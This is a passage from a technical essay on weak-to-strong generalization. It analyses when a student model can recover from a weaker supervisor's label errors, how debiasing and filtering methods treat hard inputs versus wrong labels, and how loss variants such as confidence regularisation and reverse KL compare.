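| Half the correct weight (b = a/2) | 0.25a² | a² | Harms |
| Ignored (b = 0) | a² | a² | None |

Erasing a relevant feature therefore helps only if the supervisor gives it the wrong sign or more than twice its correct weight. When a supervisor underuses a feature, the feature predicts the supervisor's errors, but erasing the feature quadruples the resulting error in the third row.

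The last row points to a limit of the linear theories. If the supervisor ignores a feature that hard inputs require, the student learns to ignore it too, so erasing the feature doesn't reduce the student's performance. Linear students in this analysis can drop some of their supervisor's errors, but they can't learn to use a feature that has no effect on the supervisor's labels.

The formula also implies that the more accurate supervisor can be the worse choice. Suppose a student can represent the whole truth. One supervisor has an error of 2, all of which the student can represent, and another has an error of 5, of which the student can represent 1. The student's error is 2 with the first supervisor and 1 with the second. Li and Cai prove that when several supervisors are available, weighting them by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting for the student, relative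 to the error that can be avoided.

### Learning hard patterns from correct labels

A nonlinear student can learn patterns that its supervisor cannot use. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves this for small image-style networks. The supervisor is a linear network, and the student has an additional nonlinear layer. Each input contains a patch of random noise and two signals that depend on the class. Easy signals have a fixed form for each class. Hard signals appear sometimes as a pattern and sometimes as its exact negative, so a linear network's responses to them cancel out.

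Some inputs contain only easy signals, some only hard signals, and some both. The supervisor can learn to correctly label nearly all inputs with an easy signal, but however long it trains, it is right exactly half the time on inputs with only hard signals. In one simulation, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% only hard ones, and 30% both. The supervisor scored 85.1%, close to the best expected score of 85%, and almost all its errors fell on inputs with only hard signals.

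The inputs with both signals make it possible for the student to improve. The supervisor labels them correctly because of the easy signal, and the student sees the hard signal alongside those correct labels. Oh and colleagues trained students on different amounts of weakly labelled data:

- With 75 inputs, the student fitted every training label but its test accuracy stayed close to the supervisor's.
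- With 2,000 inputs, its test accuracy rose above the supervisor's.
- With 20,000 inputs, it reached near-perfect test accuracy early in training, then got worse as it went on fitting the labels.

For large datasets, a student whose training stops at the right moment provably gives the true answer even on training inputs with wrong labels. The proof does not cover the decline seen in experiments when training continued past that point, where accuracy often settled at the supervisor's level or below.

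The student starts to forget because the wrong labels come to dominate the gradient. Of the 20,000 inputs, about 3,000 have wrong labels. If the student has learned to put 99% probability on the true answer everywhere, each correct label pushes on it with a strength of 0.01 and each wrong label with a strength of 0.99. The 17,000 correct labels then contribute 170 in total, and the 3,000 wrong ones contribute 2,970. Further training mostly teaches the student its supervisor's errors, which shift its responses to the hard signals in the wrong direction.

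This setup also shows how an error penalty might do harm, although Oh and colleagues did not test one. An input with a hard signal has a 25% chance of a wrong label, while other inputs have almost none, so the student's responses to hard signals predict supervisor errors. A penalty that removed those responses from the first layer would leave the student unable to classify inputs that contain only hard signals. It would remove them even though most labels on inputs with a hard signal are correct.

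The researchers also ran a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness, surrounded every digit with noise, and paired digits that were both odd or both even. The models had to classify each pair as odd or even. A pair of dimmed digits represented an input with only hard signals. The supervisor was a small network trained on 500 pairs with gold labels, and the table gives average accuracy over five runs.

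| Weakly labelled pairs | Supervisor | Student | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The gain rises and then shrinks, as the theory predicts. But the standard deviation of the student's accuracy across runs was 1.2 to 4 points, so the trend is weak evidence. The figures are averages over all pairs and don't show how much of the gain came from pairs of dimmed digits.

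### Hard features from pretraining

A student may also have learned the hard features before training on weak labels. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a task with an easy part that is specific to the task and a hard part that many tasks share. The supervisor can't learn the hard part, but the student learned it in pretraining. After one step of training on weak labels, the student has learned the easy part and kept the hard part.

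A student's gain can also depend on how its supervisor was trained. In ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, a supervisor with too small a penalty fits random noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove some of the resulting error. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above the ideal size, a student trained by the same method never does better, because it shrinks weights that are already small enough or too small, which only adds error. A student can still beat an ideally tuned supervisor if its penalty suits the task better, for example because pretraining has shown which features matter.

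Pretraining may also narrow down the relevant feature without identifying it. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Awano and Suzuki analyse a student that must predict a reward, a score for how good a reply is. The reward depends on several features of the input, each a direction in a high-dimensional space. Pretraining has taught the student a small subspace that contains the direction for the current task, and nearly all its training inputs come from that subspace. They prove that weak labels lead many of the student's neurons to the right direction. The number of examples needed grows with the size of the subspace, not of the whole space.

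However, the supervisor in this model already has the direction almost exactly right, and its errors limit how precisely the student can learn it. The theorem explains how weak labels can bring out a latent ability, but not how a student corrects a supervisor that is wrong on most hard inputs.

Awano and Suzuki also prove that features for other tasks survive weak-to-strong training if the student has more neurons for those tasks than for the current one. In their analysis, ordinary fine-tuning on the true reward overwrote other features that resembled the target. But that fine-tuning also drew inputs from the whole space and did not apply the nonlinear transformation that weak-to-strong training applies to labels, so using the true reward may not have been the only cause of the overwriting.

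If a student's ability on hard inputs comes mainly from pretraining, an error penalty could be especially harmful. A supervisor that can't use the hard features gives labels that contain little information about them. If the penalty erased these features, further training on the same labels would be unlikely to restore them.

### Spurious correlations

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) splits the error of both the supervisor and the student into a part from noisy labels and a part from spurious correlations, such as the one between boats and water in photographs. In its model, inputs fall into groups, such as boats on water and boats on land, and each network has features that encode the group. The less the student's group features resemble the supervisor's, the fewer dimensions of group information the student picks up from the weak labels.

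This analysis covers cues that suggest a particular answer, but an input can be hard without suggesting one. The weak-to-strong experiments described so far don't measure how much an error penalty hurts performance on hard inputs either.

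## Can a training method tell a hard input from a wrong label?

Suppose the supervisor labels a program correct, and the student gives that label a probability of 20%. The label may be wrong because the supervisor missed a bug, or it may be right and the student may have misread difficult code. The loss is 1.61 in both cases, because it depends only on the label and the probability the student gives it.

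Tracking the loss on an example during training isn't enough to tell whether the input is hard or the label is wrong. Neural networks tend to fit common patterns first, so they are slow to learn both correct labels that depend on a rarely needed skill and wrong labels that contradict patterns they already know. Yet several debiasing methods use the loss to decide which examples to emphasise, and methods for noisy labels use it to decide which to discard.

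### What a disagreement means

On a question with two answers, a loss above 0.69 means that the student leans towards the answer the supervisor rejected, so exactly one of them is right. Let s be the supervisor's error rate on some kind of input and t the student's. If their errors are independent,

P(label is wrong | disagreement) = s(1 − t) / [s(1 − t) + t(1 − s)]

If the student and supervisor disagree, the label is more likely to be wrong than right exactly when the supervisor's error rate, s, is greater than the student's, t. In the example of 1,000 programs, a student that uses the careful rule errs on 10% of programs, while the supervisor errs on 5% of easy programs and 40% of hard ones. When they disagree, the label is therefore wrong 86% of the time on hard programs and 32% of the time on easy ones.

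The table shows how some simple treatments change the training labels on the 300 hard programs.

| Treatment | Weight on correct labels | Weight on wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 120 | 40% |
| Count each disagreement five times | 252 | 552 | 69% |
| Drop disagreements | 162 | 12 | 7% |
| Drop disagreements, but the student guesses on hard programs | 90 | 60 | 40% |
| Drop programs on which the supervisor is unsure | 0 | 0 | – |

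Emphasising labels that disagree with the student's answer makes most of the training signal on hard programs wrong. Dropping those labels works well here, but only because the student already knows the careful rule. Every remaining label matches the student's own answer, so dropping disagreements also removes the 18 correct labels that could have fixed its mistakes on hard programs. A student that guesses would lose half the data, and the remaining labels would be no more accurate.

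### Methods that emphasise high-loss examples

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a model normally, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. The method assumes that the labels are correct and that the first model fails where an unwanted cue misleads it. With gold labels in the example, a first model that learned the shallow rule would fail on 155 programs, 120 of them hard. Counting all 155 five times would raise the hard programs' share of the training weight from 30% to 48%.

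If the supervisor wrote the labels, a first model that learned the shallow rule would match every training label, so the second round would change nothing. A first model that learned the careful rule would disagree with 224 labels, of which about 140 are wrong. Giving those 224 extra weight produces the 69% in the table. The better the first model is at the task, the more the second round trains the student on the supervisor's errors.

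*Learning from Failure* (Nam and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks together. One uses a modified loss that exaggerates whatever it finds easy, which makes it deliberately biased. The other, the main network, gives each example a weight that compares the two losses:

weight = biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + main network's loss)

Nam and colleagues assume that the unwanted cue is easier to learn than the task. The effect of weak labels then depends on what is easy for the biased network to learn. Suppose it learns the truth first and gives the true answer 90% probability, while the main network still gives it 50%. A correct label then gets a weight of 0.13 and a wrong one 0.77, so the wrong labels, 15.5% of the total, carry more than half the weight.

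If the biased network instead learns to imitate the supervisor, the method could help. For example, if it assigns 95% probability to every supervisor label, right or wrong, and the main network assigns 90% to the true answer, correct labels get a weight of 0.33 and wrong ones 0.02. However, large pretrained students seem to learn the true answers before they learn the supervisor's errors. In the 2023 experiments, their accuracy on gold labels often rose and then fell, which makes the harmful case more likely.

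In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2021) replace the hand-built bias-only model with a very small language model trained on the same data, and combine it with the main model by product-of-experts. They assume that a small model can learn little besides shortcuts, so the examples it gets wrong are the ones worth studying. Under weak supervision, the small model may be about as capable as the supervisor whose labels it learns. Using it as the bias-only model would then have much the same effect as using the supervisor itself, which doubled the share of the training signal from wrong labels in the earlier calculation.

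### Mapping the training data

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) proposed a finer diagnosis based on the probability that a model gives to each example's label after every pass through the data. The average of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. They call examples with high confidence and low variability easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability hard to learn, and those with high variability ambiguous.

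The researchers found that the hard-to-learn region often contains labelling errors, and that ambiguous examples most improved accuracy on data from other sources. When they flipped the labels of some easy examples and retrained, those examples moved towards the hard-to-learn region. A developer might therefore delete the hard-to-learn examples and concentrate on the ambiguous ones. This assumes that most labels are right and that the errors are too irregular for the model to learn.

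A weak supervisor's errors can fall anywhere on such a map. Errors that follow a simple pattern, such as those on the longest prompts in the OpenAI experiments, may look easy to learn. Errors that the student never learns during training look hard to learn, as do correct labels on inputs beyond its ability. Errors that it learns only later in training look ambiguous. If the student's probability for a label rises over five passes from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, for example, the confidence is 0.58 and the variability 0.26. The student may have learned to find a real bug or learned which bugs the supervisor misses.

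### Keeping the labels the supervisor is sure of

A filter can use the supervisor's confidence instead of the student's loss. Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but not once they were 70% to 80% accurate. The pattern was the same on language tasks and chess puzzles.

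They don't explain the crossover, but the programs example suggests a reason. A supervisor that is 95% confident on easy programs and 60% confident on hard ones gives 700 confident labels, of which only 35 are wrong. Keeping only those labels discards the labels on all 300 hard programs, 180 of them correct and 120 wrong. This helps when wrong labels would otherwise overwhelm the training, and helps less as the labels improve.

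Training on perfect labels for easy inputs does not guarantee better accuracy on hard ones. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned models on correct answers to chess puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. The models improved on average, often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 and above, they did about as well as the same models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On language tasks, the researchers kept the number of training examples fixed and included harder questions. Accuracy generally rose, although small models got worse once the questions were too hard for them.

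Burns and colleagues also tried generalised cross-entropy, the loss that *Learning from Failure* uses for its biased network. This loss reduces the influence of labels to which the student assigns low probability. It did no better than ordinary cross-entropy as a defence against weak labels.

### Learning when to trust the supervisor

Uzunoğlu and colleagues filtered weak labels with a trust function, a small network that uses more information than a confidence filter does. They measured it by AUC, the probability that a random correct label scores higher than a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Its AUC averaged 0.92 on multiple-choice questions. With a supervisor of 1.7 billion parameters, it was 0.83 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

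For Omni-MATH, the researchers trained the network on gold labels from MATH, an easier dataset. This table, calculated from their results, shows which of the 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor's answers the filter kept.

| Difficulty rating | Problems | Kept | Share kept | Kept answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 71% | 80% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 31% | 67% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 9% | 65% |
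| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 4% | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 2% | 21% |

The two hardest bands contain two thirds of the problems but only 51 of the 416 answers kept, and about four fifths of those 51 are wrong. Some loss of hard problems is unavoidable, because a filter can't keep correct labels that the supervisor never produced. The low accuracy of the kept answers is a separate failure, since the network accepted wrong answers that it should have rejected. With a supervisor of 8 billion parameters, the filter kept 110 answers in these bands, and 44% were right.

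Students still improved on AIME, a competition on which this supervisor scored 4.3%. An 8-billion-parameter student rose from 18.9% to 26.6% with filtered weak labels, compared with 27.4% with gold labels. But it also reached 26.0% with randomly chosen weak labels, so the filter added little. Earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve even when their training rewards are spurious, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the test with a Llama student on MATH problems. The filter mattered much more there, as unfiltered labels lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 43.0% and filtered labels raised it to 51.1%.

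The filter prefers easy inputs, so part of its benefit might come from easier examples rather than cleaner labels. The researchers tested this on chess by training students on randomly chosen weakly labeled puzzles with the same mix of ratings as the filtered set. A student with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% it reached with the filter. The largest student, with 14 billion, fell from 38.1% to 35.9%, but reached 44.1% with the filter. Easier puzzles helped the small student, but the large one benefited from something else that the filter selected for. Only 4.7% of the filtered labels differed from the gold ones, so replacing them with gold labels changed little. Some of those differences were not real errors, because a chess engine often preferred the supervisor's move to the official answer.

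The study reports students' accuracy by benchmark, which partly separates hard questions from easier ones. All of AIME is hard for the supervisor, and ARC-Challenge has harder science questions than ARC-Easy. But the chess results are averaged over puzzles of all ratings, so they don't show whether students improved on the hard ones.

The trust function improves with more gold labels. On chess, its AUC rose from 0.76 with 100 labels to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. But a function trained on chess had an AUC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. On the knowledge and mathematics tasks, the researchers also used gold labels from the target dataset to decide how many examples to keep. As an alternative, they used 3,000 gold-labelled chess puzzles to set a threshold, which kept 16% of the pool and held the error rate below 10%.

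### Selecting labels by agreement

Several supervisors can check one another. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, used this idea to train a process reward model, which scores each step in a chain of reasoning. The questions were about genetics, such as whether suppressing one gene changes the activity of another. Six supervisors voted on every step, and the majority vote became the label. Three votes came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that judged the step under different prompts. Each of the other three came from a smaller Qwen model that continued the reasoning eight times from that step and voted according to how often it reached the right answer.

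The researchers scored agreement on a step as 1 minus the variance of the votes, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0.75 for an even split. They then averaged this score over the 20 most similar steps to get a second score. They divided the steps into four groups by whether each score was high or low. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for the answers the reward model picked as the best of eight. The questions were about a type of cell absent from its training data.

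| Supervisors agree on the step | They agree on similar steps | Trained on this group alone | Trained with the top group added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.4 | – |
| Yes | No | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| No | Yes | 57.5 | 64.7 |
| No | No | 52.4 | 64.2 |

Without a reward model, the first answer scored 53.2, and training one on every label raised the score to 64.0. Training on only the steps with the least agreement was useless, but adding them to the top group did no harm and may have helped slightly. Chan and colleagues suggest that a minority of these steps are hard rather than incorrect. Their method of selecting examples aims for equal shares of all four groups, and with 100,000 examples it scored about 64.5, slightly better than training on all 351,000.

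On a second task, linking genetic variants to disease, the results were less consistent. With one measure of similarity, the group with the least agreement gave 85.2% accuracy and the group with the most gave 79.0%. With another measure, the group with the least agreement gave 80.3% and the group with the most gave 82.4%. Agreement is therefore not a reliable guide to which labels are worth keeping. Chan and colleagues don't report accuracy on hard questions separately, so we can't confirm from their data that the low-agreement steps included hard ones.

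The method needs no gold labels for individual steps, but it needs the correct final answer to every training question. The judges' prompts include this answer, and a continuation counts as a success only if it reaches it. In the weak-to-strong setting, the correct answer is the gold label, which is unavailable.

### Information that separates the two cases

A small sample of gold labels on hard inputs would help a developer decide when to trust the supervisor. On 50 hard programs, the careful student and the supervisor would disagree about 21 times, and gold labels would show that the supervisor was wrong in about 18 of those cases. If the two were equally accurate, the supervisor would be wrong on 18 or more of 21 disagreements in fewer than one in 1,000 samples. The developer could then safely discount the supervisor's label wherever the two disagree on a hard program. Gold labels on easy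 programs would suggest the opposite policy, because the supervisor is usually right there. The Omni-MATH results show that a filter that learned from easier problems can also misjudge hard ones.

Models of several sizes can also help tell a hard input from a wrong label, if they learned the task from something other than the weak labels. We would expect the patterns below if larger models were always at least as good as smaller ones.

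| Input | Label | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Right | Agree with the label | Agree |
| Easy | Wrong | Disagree | Disagree |
| Hard | Right | Often disagree | Agree |
| Hard | Wrong | Often agree | Disagree |

If larger models agree with a label more often than smaller ones do, that suggests a hard input with a correct label, while falling agreement suggests the label repeats a small model's mistake. An input too hard for every model would still look like an easy one with a wrong label. So would a question with a tempting wrong option that leads even the most capable models to reject the correct answer. Training all the models on the supervisor's labels would make this comparison unreliable, because agreement could then grow with size through imitation.

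Independent supervisors can also help, but keeping only the labels they agree on discards most hard inputs. Suppose six supervisors are each right on 95% of easy programs and 60% of hard ones, with independent errors. If the developer keeps only unanimous labels, 8% of those on hard programs are wrong, down from 40%. The filter keeps about 15 of the 300 hard programs, compared with 515 of the 700 easy ones. Real supervisors are also unlikely to be independent. All six in the genetics study were Qwen models, and when two language models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. If six supervisors all erred on the same hard programs, they would be unanimous on all 300, and 40% of the labels would still be wrong.

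## Can a different penalty spare the hard inputs?

A developer who can't tell hard inputs from mislabelled ones can keep every label and change the loss instead. Three such changes differ mainly in the information they require. Confidence regularisation requires a known cue, the auxiliary confidence loss requires only the weak labels, and a penalty applied within levels of difficulty requires a measure of difficulty.

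### Confidence regularisation

Product-of-experts loses accuracy because examples solvable from the cue contribute little to training. Utama and colleagues designed confidence regularisation to keep those examples. The main model learns from all of them, but it learns to be less confident where the cue reveals the answer.

The method has four steps:

1. Train a bias-only model on the cue. For each training example, record the probability β that it gives to the correct answer. This is the bias weight.
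2. Train a teacher, a model with the same architecture as the main one, on the task in the ordinary way, and record its probabilities p for each example.
3. Flatten the teacher's probabilities according to the bias weight.
4. Train the main model to match the flattened probabilities.

The formula for the third step, for answer j, is

scaled pⱼ = pⱼ^(1 − β) / Σₖ pₖ^(1 − β)

If the teacher gives three answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, a bias weight β of 0.8 changes them to about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. A bias weight of 0.1 hardly changes them, giving 0.87, 0.06 and 0.06. Unless β is exactly 1, the teacher's most probable answer stays the most probable, which product-of-experts does not guarantee.

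The table compares the method with plain training on the test sets described earlier. Figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Training data and cue | Test data | Plain training | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, shared words | Ordinary | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| | HANS | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| MNLI, hypothesis alone | Ordinary | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| | Hard subset | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| FEVER, claim alone | Ordinary | 85.8 | 86.4 |
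| | Symmetric | 57.9 | 60.5 |
| QQP, shared words | Ordinary, duplicates | 88.4 | 85.0 |
| | Ordinary, non-duplicates | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| | PAWS, duplicates | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| | PAWS, non-duplicates | 9.8 | 19.8 |

On MNLI and FEVER, the method improved accuracy where the cue points to the wrong label, with almost no loss elsewhere. The gain on HANS was as large as with product-of-experts. Part of this gain was unrelated to the cue, because training the main model on the teacher's unscaled probabilities already raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%.

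The method did worse on QQP, the dataset of question pairs. The shared-words model solves almost 80% of QQP's training examples, most of them with a bias weight above 0.8. At a weight of 0.8, a teacher's 95% confidence in one of two answers shrinks to 64%. Most of the training targets are then close to 50/50, and the main model learns too little from them to keep its accuracy on ordinary data. Utama and colleagues found that adding 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data helped: the method then scored 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, against 71.6% for plain training on the same data. In most of the added pairs the cue points to the wrong answer, and the pairs came with correct labels, which a weak supervisor can't be relied on to provide.

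Computing the bias weight also requires the gold label of every training example. A developer without gold labels could instead use the bias-only model's probability for the weak label. Suppose the supervisor itself serves as the bias-only model in the example of 1,000 programs, and its confidence matches its accuracy. The bias weight is then 0.95 on easy programs and 0.60 on hard ones. If the teacher gives the supervisor's label a probability of 95% on every program, scaling lowers this to 54% on easy programs and 76% on hard ones. The student therefore learns to be more confident in the supervisor's label on hard programs, where that label is less reliable.

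Scaling also never changes which answer is most probable, so a student that matches these targets gives the supervisor's answer on every program and scores 60% on the hard ones. Confidence regularisation doesn't erase features from the student, but it can't correct an error that the teacher has copied. It works better against a known cue on easy inputs. If raters favour long replies, for instance, the method lowers the student's confidence on pairs where the rater chose the longer reply and leaves the other pairs almost unchanged.

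### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues had no known cue to work with. Their auxiliary confidence loss adds a second term to the usual one, so that the student trains partly on its own answers:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h)

Here CE is the cross-entropy, f is the student's probability for one of two answers, w is the supervisor's probability for that answer, and h is the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. The loss equals cross-entropy against the mixed target (1 − α)w + αh.

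Suppose the student gives an 80% probability that a program is buggy and the supervisor gives 30%. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 30%. With α = 0.5, the target is 65%, so the student becomes less sure but still calls the program buggy. With α = 0.75, the target is 82.5%, so training makes the student slightly more confident that the program is buggy.

The researchers raised α from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They rounded the student's answers at a threshold set for each batch so that exactly half counted as "yes". This uses the fact that the two answers are equally common. The moving threshold made little difference for most pairs of models, though it helped significantly in a few settings. It is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

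With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It reduced copying so much that, in a handful of settings, students matched the correct answers more often than the supervisor's labels they had trained on. With this loss, stopping training when gold accuracy peaked added only about 5 points of PGR, a third of what it added under plain fine-tuning.

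Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. On some tasks the loss gave little or no benefit or did harm, such as those where larger models do worse even when trained on gold labels. Two simpler losses that only push the student's probability away from 50% worked less well in fine-tuning, and they failed when one answer was much more common than the other.

### Tests on other models

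EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested the confidence loss on open models, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 language datasets where there was room for improvement. Two statistical tests of the size of the improvement gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the evidence for a typical gain is weak. The number of wins looks more convincing by itself, since chance alone would produce a count that high about once in 75 tries. The weaker evidence from the two tests implies that the five datasets where the confidence loss did worse had some of the larger differences.

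The researchers had not expected much. By their estimate, the gap between these two models falls in the range where the 2023 results also showed little effect. They tried other changes too:

- An entropy penalty, which uses the student's unrounded probabilities in place of h, was not convincingly better than cross-entropy.
- Training only on the examples where the student is unsure was no better either. Such a rule confines the supervisor's influence to the inputs that the student finds hard, where the supervisor is likely to be at its worst.
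- Relabelling the data with the trained student and training a fresh copy on the new labels did not consistently help. This closely resembles the distillation step in confidence regularisation, which had raised accuracy on HANS when the labels were gold.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) compares several losses for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student under two supervisors. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three question-answering datasets. Reverse KL and selective training are explained below.

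| Supervisor and task | Supervisor | Plain | Confidence loss | Reverse KL | Selective | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 78.5 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
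| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, a very weak one, it did best on SciQ but pushed the student below the supervisor on BoolQ. So the 2023 pattern, in which gains grow with the gap in ability, doesn't hold on every task. Even at its best with GPT-2, the loss closed only about 60% of the gap.

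Reverse KL is a smaller change, and it is the only existing loss in the table that beat plain fine-tuning every time. Plain fine-tuning on the supervisor's probabilities amounts to minimising the divergence Σ w log(w/f), where w is the supervisor's probability and f the student's. Reverse KL swaps the two, giving Σ f log(f/w). Suppose a student gives the true answer 90%. If the supervisor is unsure and gives that answer 40%, the plain divergence is 0.75 and the reverse one 0.55. If the supervisor is confidently wrong and gives it 5%, they are 1.99 and 2.38. Reverse KL therefore penalises disagreement less where the supervisor is unsure, which for a well-calibrated supervisor means the inputs it finds hard. The divergence is still lowest when the student reproduces the supervisor's probabilities exactly, so reverse KL slows copying but doesn't remove the incentive to copy.

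*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) combined the reversed loss with the confidence term on a task of recognising harmless replies, with GPT-2 series models. The confidence term slightly improved the students, and the reversed loss consistently beat the standard one. The experiment set α to only 0.2 because the confidence term is unstable in the small batches it used.

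### When the student is unsure

The confidence loss keeps whatever the student leans towards, right or wrong. On the hard programs in the example, the supervisor gives its own label 60%. With α = 0.5, the mixed target for the student's answer is 80% if the supervisor agrees and 70% if it doesn't. If the student fitted each program separately, the supervisor could never overturn its answer. The student's accuracy on hard programs would then be whatever it was when the confidence term reached full strength:

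- A student that already traces the code keeps its 90%.
- A student that can only guess keeps its 50%, which is worse than the supervisor's 60%.

The loss erases no features, so it doesn't cause the damage that an error penalty can. Its success on hard inputs depends on the student having the right answer before the loss takes over. That answer can come from pretraining or from early fine-tuning, when students tend to learn the truth before the supervisor's errors. The student may often have lacked it on BoolQ, where plain fine-tuning under GPT-2 brought it to only 65.9%, so many of the answers that the loss reinforced were probably wrong. Burns and colleagues report their gains by dataset and model size, not by question difficulty, so the averages could hide losses on questions that the students found hard.

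In selective training, Lang, Huang and Li trained the student to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. This requires gold labels, which they took from other datasets. The student then trained on its own answer where the predicted probability was above 80%, and elsewhere on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. Selective training had the highest accuracy in all six rows of the table.

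The gain on hard inputs is less clear, because the method falls back on the supervisor where the student is unsure. The published examples also mix difficulty with whether the proposed answer is correct. The model was 99.6% sure that it could judge "cancer" as the answer to a question about uncontrolled cell division, but only 13.4% sure about "acid snow" as the product of nitrogen and sulfur oxides in rain. All three high-scoring examples pair a question with its correct answer, and all three low-scoring ones pair a question with a tempting wrong answer. The low scores may therefore reflect the plausible wrong answers more than the difficulty of the science.

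The supervisor's confidence is no better a guide than the student's. Uzunoğlu and colleagues note that signals based on a model's output can lead us to trust confident errors and distrust correct but uncertain answers. When they selected labels by the supervisor's confidence, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 85.7% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 86.0% when they chose labels at random.

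Giving the student's own answers more weight can also keep it from learning what the supervisor is meant to teach. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports a test on GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers couldn't train with a custom loss, so they gave each training question two answers, one from the weak teacher and one from the strong model. Accuracy improved, but the student learned less of the style that the weak teacher's answers were meant to pass on. In alignment, weak labels may similarly convey preferences about how an assistant should behave, and a student trained mostly on its own answers would learn less of them.

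### A penalty within each level of difficulty

Neither of these losses removes features that predict the supervisor's errors. A developer who wants to remove some of them could compare only inputs of equal difficulty. In the notation used earlier, the student would minimise

H(S | Z) + λ · I(Z; E | D)

The last term measures how much information the representation Z carries about the supervisor's errors E once the difficulty D is known. Encoding difficulty alone doesn't increase this term, so the student can keep that information without penalty.

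To show the effect in the example of 1,000 programs, suppose that half the programs at each difficulty level have misleading variable names, such as a variable called "total" that holds an average. The supervisor errs on 5% of easy programs whether or not the names are misleading. On hard programs, it errs on 70% of the 150 with misleading names and 10% of the 150 without. That makes 105 + 15 = 120 errors, the same 40% error rate on hard programs as before.

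The table shows how many bits each feature reveals about the supervisor's errors, and so what each penalty charges for it.

| Feature in the representation | Ordinary penalty, I(Z; E) | Penalty within levels, I(Z; E given D) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.13 | 0 |
| Misleading names | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The ordinary penalty is nearly three times as large for difficulty as for the names. The penalty within difficulty levels applies only to the names, and it is larger for them than the ordinary penalty is, because the names' effect is clearer when hard programs are compared with one another.

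Suppose a student judges programs by tracing the code, which gives the right answer 90% of the time. It can see a program's difficulty and variable names but can't compute the supervisor's shallow rule. On hard programs with misleading names, its traced answer matches the weak label only 34% of the time. The student fits the labels better by giving the opposite answer, which is right on 10% of those programs. Students in the 2023 experiments learned a similar inversion when the errors fell on the longest prompts.

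| Training | Easy programs | Hard, ordinary names | Hard, misleading names | All hard programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Ordinary penalty that erases tracing too | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Penalty within levels | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An ordinary penalty may erase the features used for tracing because they indicate that a program is hard, leaving this student to guess. Applying the penalty within each difficulty level removes the names instead. Without them, the student stops inverting the traced answer on hard programs, because the weak labels there match that answer 58% of the time overall.

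This works only because the student can't compute the shallow rule. If it could, it would match every label without using the names, and both this penalty and the ordinary one would be zero.

The developer needs gold labels for a sample of inputs, to know where the supervisor erred, and a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from those errors. If "hard" means that the supervisor got the input wrong, E is the same for every input within a difficulty level, so the penalty is zero for every student.

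### When the cue also marks harder programs

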